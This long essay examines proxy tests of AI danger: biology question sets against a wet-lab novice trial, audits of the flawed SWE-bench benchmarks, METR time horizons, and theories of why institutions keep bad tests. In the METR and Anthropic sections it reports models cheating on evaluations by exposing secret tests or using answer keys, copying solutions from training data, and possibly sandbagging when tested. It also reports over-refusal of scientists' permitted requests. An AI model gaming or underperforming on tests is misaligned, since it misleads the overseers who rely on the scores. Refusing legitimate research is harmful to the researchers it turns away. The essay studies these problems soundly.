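When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of precautions for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but it did not claim that Opus 4 could provide this help. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. According to Hindustan Times, results on tests like SecureBio's influenced these decisions.

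Developers therefore treat a low score as a reason to think the model is safe, and a high score only as the absence of that reason. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but also that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions. Both conclusions make sense if wrongly passing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a safe one.

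Anthropic had evidence besides question sets. Its ten reported biological evaluations of Opus 4 included a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon with and without the model. But outsiders could not check the marking scheme, and Ho and Berg found the cutoff confusing. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a significant additional risk, but people using only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%.

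Flagging a safe model also does harm, because stronger safeguards can block questions from scientists with good reasons to ask them. Researchers at the think tank RAND report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) that the leading commercial models frequently refused their requests, particularly on tasks involving viral proteins.

Half of the developers in Ho and Berg's review (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk, so the public had no results for their models.

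### Two studies of novices

In February 2026, two research groups published studies of whether models with high scores help beginners. They got very different results with models of the same generation.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people computer-based tasks from eight test sets, including LAB-Bench and SecureBio's virology test. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks, and most did only one task, either with AI or without it. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four test sets for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who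 had only the internet.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. Only ten people answered the conventional question sets, and some participants had tested language models before. The bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues measured uplift with the same kind of test whose meaning is in doubt. Participants could copy answers from the model, so their scores partly reflect how well the model does on the test by itself.

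Even so, novices with access to the models often did worse than the models did alone. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a much more demanding criterion in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks modelled on how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

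The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the outcome.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

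| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices in two groups | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| What counted as success | Accurate answers | Samples that met set standards |
| Main result, AI relative to internet only | 4.16 times as accurate | 0.79 times as likely to finish the core sequence |
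| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Later estimate from all five tasks | None | 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial shows that a large gain on computer-based tasks is weak evidence of a similar gain in laboratory work. Dividing one ratio by the other would not show how much of the uplift disappears in a laboratory, because the two ratios measure different things in different people. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

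### Why the trial shows neither zero uplift nor safety

Only nine people finished the core sequence. If two more participants with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. The interval in the table is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. At the 6.6% rate they saw, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

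Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and participants' skill. The model produced the estimate of 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling.

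The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the steps are not independent, because someone who gives up early also misses every later step, so one small advantage at the start can show up many times. The clearest difference on any one task was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance in the full group.

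*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes how 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records predicted the trial's results beforehand. Hong and colleagues report that these forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The trial clearly contradicts the second figure. But the ratio of the two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside both of the trial's intervals, so the forecasters may have correctly estimated how much AI multiplies success while misjudging how hard the work is.

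The result also does not establish that AI models are safe now. The participants used models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. All the participants were novices, and someone with some training might finish far more often and make better use of the same advice.

The setting also differed from a real attempt. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory, worked with an easier virus than influenza, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so their success rates may overstate what an amateur could do alone. However, they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home, and had no strong motive to persevere, which may have had the opposite effect. Nobody knows how these differences affect the ratio between the two groups' success rates.

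### Clumsy hands or bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) undermines the view that the trial proved tacit knowledge protects us. Some readers had drawn that conclusion because the models seemed to know enough and the novices still failed. The paper reports how SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

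The DNA assembly task begins with a planning step that anyone could do at a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. On closer examination, only 29 people used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of about 41% at the practical stage. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which implied a rate of about 21% and made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one.

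The models had often given bad advice at the planning step, even though Active Site had chosen them partly for their LAB-Bench scores on questions about this kind of task. A likely reason is that a test question includes everything the model needs, while a novice may leave out something important without realising it. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap. Many of the seven models they tested scored around 80% when asked which software tool performs a given function, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic research situation.

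Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they identified and handle badly worded requests better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the 18% who did in the internet group.

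That calculation is generous to the models. The 29 people who got the planning right were probably more careful or more able than the rest, so the others might have failed at the bench anyway. SecureBio also makes the virology test and has an interest in showing that work done on a computer matters. A model that avoids an old mistake could make a new one at a later step. Only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more completed work, and Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for late 2026.

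### How a dangerous model could pass

So far the more likely error has been to overestimate a model because it does well on questions, but question sets can also underestimate one. A score depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If testers ask each question only once, a determined user who spends months finding better prompts may get much better results from the same model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* therefore treats scores as lower limits on what a model can do, except where answers have leaked into the model's training data.

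A related problem is how to score refusals, which Zhang and colleagues counted as zero on one of their test sets. That is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user receives, but it can hide abilities that a user could still reach by getting around the safeguards. In the same study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

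A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. SecureBio lists this among the sources of uncertainty that researchers have not conclusively resolved. It could also happen in a laboratory trial, but the model would have to keep underperforming through weeks of ordinary-looking conversations.

Developers have reason to prefer a low score, since a high one can lead to costly safeguards and delay a release. They could suppress a model's answers to the test questions while its underlying ability kept growing, or not try hard to elicit that ability. For this reason, Ho and Berg suggest putting more trust in tests by government institutes and other outsiders, although those testers may not get access to a model before its release.

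The largest gap is that nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists, even though they start much closer to the ability that worries governments. In written tests, Anthropic found that people with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and produced better plans for complex virology experiments than those using only the internet. All the plans still contained errors that would have made the experiments fail. A laboratory trial would show whether experts notice and fix such errors, which novices often could not do.

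### The case for question sets

SecureBio agrees that laboratory trials provide stronger evidence than question sets, much as drug developers rank trials in patients above experiments on cells. But it ranks question sets above arguments from first principles, and it defends them because they are cheap, testers can repeat them on every new model, and a poor score can rule a danger out.

Question sets are not always cheaper than laboratory trials, according to figures from a co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million. The virology test cost an estimated $0.4 million, but LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, about 50% more than the trial. SecureBio estimates that developing a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is consistent with the figure for its virology test but well below the figure for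 LAB-Bench.

Question sets save money when they are reused. A $0.4 million test used on 20 models costs $20,000 per model, plus computing. METR replies that models now surpass experts on most new question sets within months, which shortens the sets' useful life. It also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little. That is true, but participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between models from three companies, so we cannot tell from the result which model helped or misled them. Judging each model separately would require a different group of participants for each, and costs would rise quickly.

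The claim that question sets can rule out danger has weakened the most. Developers used to argue that a model which scored below human experts could not add much risk. This argument was already weak, since a novice might benefit from a model that knows more than they do but less than an expert. It no longer applies to the leading models, which now outscore experts. Question sets can still help rule out danger from smaller or older models, provided that testers elicited the models' abilities properly. A harder question set might do the same for a leading model, until the next generation passes it.

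### Why developers still rely on them

Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of full-time work by a team of four. If a company waited for such a trial, its competitors would have better models by the time the trial ended.

Question sets also let people compare models, because anyone with access can run the same questions on models from different companies or years. By contrast, Ho and Berg could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, although they considered the two companies' models about equally capable overall.

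SecureBio stresses that wrongly ruling out a biological danger would be far worse than a false alarm. That supports taking precautions, but it gives less support to using the question sets. If the cutoff is so low that every leading model exceeds it, a developer would make the same decision about those models without looking at the scores. The scores would still be useful for assessing less capable models and noticing a sudden jump.

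Finally, nobody can safely observe the real outcome. Making parts of a biological weapon to see whether AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers at Microsoft faced a milder form of this problem when they designed altered DNA sequences on a computer to test whether suppliers' screening would catch them. They never made the sequences to check whether they would work, after being warned that doing so might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

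Even an actual attack might not show how much AI contributes. SecureBio expects that the first attackers to use AI would be people who were almost able to carry out an attack without it, so investigators would have to work out whether the model's help had been decisive. Drug regulators can eventually check a surrogate endpoint by counting patient deaths, but the best available check on a biology question set is success with harmless organisms, which is another proxy.

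### Calibrating question sets with trials

METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, alongside the quick tests that developers run before each release. The trials would show how much uplift a given level of performance on question sets implies, and developers could use the results until the next trial. Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at the price of the first, and AI companies could share the cost. The author thinks finding people who can run such trials well is harder than paying for them.

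SecureBio has a similar idea, which it calls "correlates of uplift" after the blood measurements that researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers would record how participants in a trial used AI, then write test questions about the points where its advice helped or misled them. If a newer model gives the right advice where an older one failed, and participants in the next trial succeed more often, the questions have correctly predicted that the newer model would help people more. The analysis of the Active Site transcripts is a start because it identified specific mistakes that testers can look for in newer models.

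A trial can calibrate a question set only if it measures uplift fairly precisely, which requires many participants. By the standard approximation, a trial would need about 600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 12%. That is about eight times as many as Active Site had. Researchers could instead measure success on single tasks or intermediate steps, where around half of the participants succeed and differences are easier to detect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that these are less direct proxies for completing the whole sequence. An easier core sequence or a longer trial would also produce more completions, but the easier sequence would make the test less realistic and the longer trial would delay the results.

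Two trials a year would also yield only four data points in two years, each for a different generation of models. Developers might train their models on the kinds of questions that had predicted uplift, which could weaken the relationship between scores and uplift. And a calibration based on novices would not apply to experts. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new.

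Money may be the easiest problem to solve. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's aims include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It could pay for several trials on the scale of Active Site's with a small part of its budget.

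Under the proposal, a dangerous model might also be on sale for several months before a trial reveals the danger. METR considers this tolerable only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. That excludes models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. For other models, the safeguards have to be ready when the results arrive. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took months to build, so METR advises developers to decide in advance which trial results would require such filters and to start building them before the trial ends.

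## Software tasks as a measure of the ability to automate AI research

Leading AI developers also test whether a model could take over the work of their own researchers. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic wrote that this ability might speed up AI progress so much that current ways of assessing and reducing risk could no longer keep up. Anthropic also treats the ability as an early warning that models can act on their own more broadly, which would matter more if a model pursued goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, prioritizes three risks, which *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) lists as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and "AI Self-improvement".

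The most direct test would be to let a model run a research programme for several months, which would be expensive and, if the worry is justified, risky. Developers give models programming tasks instead, because a large part of AI research is writing and fixing code. Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and make sense of unclear results, and fixing bugs tests little of that. As with the biology question sets, a low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

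### Which developers relied on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and Anthropic both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI's preparedness team produced it in 2024, and OpenAI reported results on it in the system card for its o1 model, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) still listed the benchmark under "AI Self-Improvement".

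Anthropic based a formal threshold on the harder problems, those it estimated would take a software engineer more than an hour. A model reached the threshold if it solved more than half of them on average over ten runs. Reaching it would suggest that the model could handle many engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic wanted stronger protection against theft of its models to be in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the threshold.

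Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 problems. Anthropic used the problems again for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and kept them for Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 had solved 21.7 of 45, just short of the threshold of 22.5. The result mattered little by then because the stronger protection was already in place. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview no longer had a separate heading for SWE-bench Verified among the autonomy tests.

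### How the benchmark scores an answer

Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone had reported an issue, such as a bug, and a programmer had fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets credit only if its code passes every test in two sets, which it cannot see. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second checks that everything else still works.

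The tests used to judge whether code is correct were written to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that is just as good. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that the paper introducing SWE-bench did not measure how well the automatic verdicts agree with human judgement. The tests can also pass code that the project would not accept. A March 2026 note by METR researchers, cited in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), is titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

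### The audit of February 2026

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that a reviewer flagged. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

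In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer had chosen. A model could solve the problem with a function of another name and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One original fix, for instance, dealt with three issues, but the benchmark described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

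The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so the true share may be higher. Even 16% is well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated, which its *SWE-bench Verified* still gives.

Tests that reject correct code make a model look less capable than it is, which can keep its score below a safety threshold. Sonnet 4.6 missed Anthropic's threshold by less than one problem, so a single faulty test could have kept it below. OpenAI did not report how many of Anthropic's 45 problems were faulty.

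Scores can also be too high because the projects are public and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from the project's later history.

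OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, adapting its approach over 15 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

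The two errors do not simply cancel out, because a remembered fix helps most when the tests are unfair. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95% in a run by the independent tester vals.ai. If that run covered all 500 problems, the model failed 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. It may have remembered what the tests required or guessed it from the surrounding code, but neither is much evidence that it could do research.

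### A successor with the same fault

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark released by the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the new benchmark as harder, more varied and built from code that models had not yet seen. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

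OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged problem by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged problem, and this review found 249 broken problems, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation about five months after making it.

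The 30% estimate applies to the whole public set. On the known figures, the share of faulty problems was nearly twice as high in the replacement as in the benchmark it replaced, though a full audit of the older benchmark might narrow the gap.

Scale AI had tried to prevent leaks, but SWE-bench Pro still had flawed problems because, like the earlier benchmark, it took them from pull requests. People write pull requests to work with each other, often after long discussions that the model never sees. The engineers also thought that 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's problems had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

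The top score of 80.3% means that the best model passed about 587 problems, but OpenAI's more lenient review left only 531 sound ones. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken problems, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

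### Three time horizons for one model

METR, which proposed regular laboratory trials for biology, measures a model's software ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then calculates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's *50% time horizon*.

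A figure in hours is easier to relate to research than a percentage of bugs fixed. A model that often fails at tasks of a few hours is unlikely to manage a project that takes months. METR used this kind of reasoning when it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, posed little risk of automating AI research. The estimate was imprecise, ranging from 75 to 350 minutes, but even 350 minutes is less than a working day.

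The imprecision did matter for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

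| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. An invented example shows how a scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those four attempts are left out. Depending on the rule, its horizon could be below, above or exactly 16 hours.

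Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. METR's usual rule treats the model as unable to solve any of the tasks it cheated on, which could be wrong if it cheated only because that was easier. Counting cheating as success treats the model as able to solve all of them. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, but a model may cheat most where it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon.

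METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is sensible, but it would be unreliable for the first model that departs from the trend. The other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

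Anthropic also found cheating in two trials of a forecasting task. Sonnet 4.6 appeared to beat the threshold, but the transcripts showed that it had used the test's own answers.

### Measuring the speed of research itself

Developers can also check whether AI is already speeding up their own research. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that this might be cheaper and better than building a representative set of test tasks. As a first attempt, four of its technical staff each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic would not have ruled out the danger if at least half had thought it could, or if their median estimate of the productivity gain had reached threefold.

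Such judgements mattered more once models began to exceed the thresholds on the task-based tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, the model exceeded the thresholds on every automated test of AI research. Only one of 18 people in the staff survey thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. In a passage posted on Hacker News by the user andsoitis, the company said it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model" and found it hard to show outsiders the basis for it. In July 2026, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its researchers and had not crossed the threshold for a dramatic acceleration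 caused by AI.

These measures are much closer to the target trait than a bug-fixing score, but they are self-reported. The company chooses which employees to ask, and those employees have a stake in the answer and have to guess how long the work would have taken without the model. The company may want a high figure to impress customers and investors, or a low one to avoid costly safeguards, so an outsider can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

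Even an honest estimate of productivity can mislead, because speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by less. If programming takes a share *f* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If programming takes half of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, the project would be at most twice as fast.

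Anthropic also uses an index of capability to track whether its models are improving faster than before. According to the same summary, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed to human research. The calculation does not depend on a staff survey, but deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused still requires judgment, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

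Outside reviewers can help by assessing claims that the public has to take on trust. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR unpublished results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, although METR saw only some of the evidence.

### Why the scores keep appearing

Both SWE-bench scores are still reported, although OpenAI no longer supports them. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still lists results. It explains in detail how it runs the test but not why it continues to do so. Morph (2026), a vendor's page, still listed both scores for Claude Fable 5 in September. Before the retraction, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had also presented results for current models from its dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

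The best reason to keep a flawed benchmark is probably that it allows comparison with older models. If the faults stay the same, a large rise in the score can still reflect real improvement, and OpenAI thinks SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal at first. But the comparisons are less exact than they look, because the set of problems and the testing software vary. OpenAI used 477 of the problems for GPT-5, Epoch uses 484, and Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. In February 2026, scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded the software that models use to work on the problems. Epoch had to test the main models again, and its default chart now leaves out the older results.

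The benchmarks also take little labour to run, because a computer grades the answers. OpenAI's GDPval avoids some of their faults by having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work, but this takes much more labour. A single percentage is convenient for marketing, too. Tech Jack Solutions describes 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro as the headline number in the launch of Fable 5. A company that stops publishing its score while its rivals continue may seem to be hiding a poor result. Companies may be starting to publish these scores less often, though, since Morph found no published SWE-bench score for Opus 5.

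OpenAI had reason to withdraw its support for SWE-bench Verified because scores had levelled off and its own model was solving problems that should have been almost impossible. It could check the benchmark without waiting for anyone to automate AI research, since an experienced programmer can read a test and see that it rejects correct code. Withdrawing was also easy because no law required the benchmark and OpenAI had a replacement to recommend. By July, AI agents could do much of the checking, which made the second audit easier.

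OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for a model. Yet it published each audit only after the best scores had reached about 80%. By February 2026, developers had been citing SWE-bench Verified in safety assessments for more than a year. OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Auditing these benchmarks before using them in safety decisions would avoid repeating the delay.

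## Why the tests lasted or were dropped

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified when it published an audit of the benchmark's faults. US agencies still screen staff with polygraphs, more than twenty years after the National Research Council found the method too inaccurate for that use. The case against the polygraph was at least as strong, so the strength of the evidence doesn't explain the difference. Social scientists have several theories about why institutions keep procedures that work badly, and each theory fits some of the eight tests better than others. Some institutions may also have been right to keep their tests.

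### Blame for one kind of error

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that officials choose policies, procedures and public statements partly to avoid blame, because people react more strongly to failure than to success. Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found a similar bias in how politicians treat public servants. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, they concluded that officials learn from performance data to avoid low scores instead of aiming for high ones.

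An official who runs a proxy test may therefore fear one of its two errors far more than the other. But having run a polygraph test probably protects an official whether or not it catches anyone. Missed spies make headlines, unlike loyal officers left without a clearance, so officials seem to have more reason to fear missing a spy. If that were their only fear, they would choose a cutoff that catches more spies, but agencies seemed to prefer lenient cutoffs.

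Hood's theory is harder to apply to drug approval, because people blame the FDA for both errors. Patients with fatal diseases want drugs sooner, and parents protested in 2025 when the agency interrupted shipments of Elevidys. Which error draws more blame seems to depend on who can complain. Families of sick children can organise, while women who failed the chromosome test in the 1970s mostly kept quiet. Hood also admits, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *The Blame Game*, that nobody has "anything approaching a systematic test" of whether strategies for avoiding blame work.

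### Numbers for people who don't trust you

The historian Theodore Porter argues that the appeal of numbers depends on who has to accept a decision. In *Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) says that unspoken judgement works best in close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal methods suit large publics far outside them. An official who applies a number can tell a suspicious outsider that anyone else would have reached the same result. In IAI's *Trust in Numbers*, Porter describes relying on numbers as a fairly conscious decision to "put aside complications in order to reduce ambiguity", one that doesn't require blind faith in calculation. He adds that a mode of calculation, once in place, "could not be turned back".

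The European Commission has to regulate rich companies from several countries, any of which might suspect it of favouring a competitor. Its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the same for all of them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but then it has to defend its own judgement.

Anthropic, however, did go back from calculation to judgement. It had set numerical thresholds for the automation of AI research, but when Claude Mythos Preview exceeded them on every automated test, the company relied mainly on the judgement of staff who had used the model. Porter's distinction still helps to explain why colleagues who had worked with the model could judge it together, but Anthropic found it hard to show outsiders the basis for its conclusion.

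### A procedure that looks responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt procedures that society considers proper, which wins them support and improves their chances of survival even if the procedures achieve little. Using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Their examples include no-smoking signs that nobody enforces and economic analyses that nobody reads. If a plan fails, its managers can point to the analysis as proof that they decided prudently. They also say that people tend to trust an employer's hiring if it uses an accepted procedure such as personality testing, which is a proxy test.

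Meyer and Rowan expect this to matter most where results are hard to judge. Where output is easy to evaluate, efficiency often decides which organisations succeed. Customers and governments can inspect a car, for example, so a manufacturer can't survive on reputation alone, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate.

Polygraph screening fits the theory in two ways. Disloyalty is hard to observe, and the test gives an agency something to point to after a spy scandal. Meyer and Rowan also expect a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does. The FBI director's waiver of the test for senior appointees, reported by ProPublica, may be an example. The contrasting case of blood donation also fits, because laboratories check every donation and blood services eventually changed the rule.

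Cancer drugs fit this explanation less well. Researchers can count deaths, but at least nine approved uses that had shown no benefit in survival or quality of life kept their approval. Measuring an outcome does not help much if nobody has to act on the result. Meyer and Rowan's article is also mainly theoretical, so it can't show how much legitimacy contributes to keeping a test in use.

### The cost of changing course

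Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains persistence by *increasing returns*, where each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. He illustrates this with an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from a half to two-thirds, and after a second red it is three-quarters. After hundreds of draws, one more ball hardly changes the mix. Early accidents therefore matter much more than later events, and the final outcome may be worse than one that was equally likely at the start.

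Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, lists four sources of increasing returns. High set-up costs encourage people to keep using what they have paid for. People get better at using a system with practice, and a system often becomes more useful as others adopt it. People also back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Pierson thinks the resulting paths are especially hard to leave in politics, where competition and learning are weak, politicians focus on the short term, and institutions are usually designed to be hard to change.

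The theory is about what makes a path hard to leave, and money already spent does not by itself make leaving harder. Other people's use of a test can make it harder. A SWE-bench Verified score is useful for comparison because other developers have reported theirs, so each new score gives the next developer another reason to report one. Other agencies' requirements similarly help keep the polygraph in use. Even after the Energy Department ended general screening, it kept testing people whom it assigned to work with agencies that required the test.

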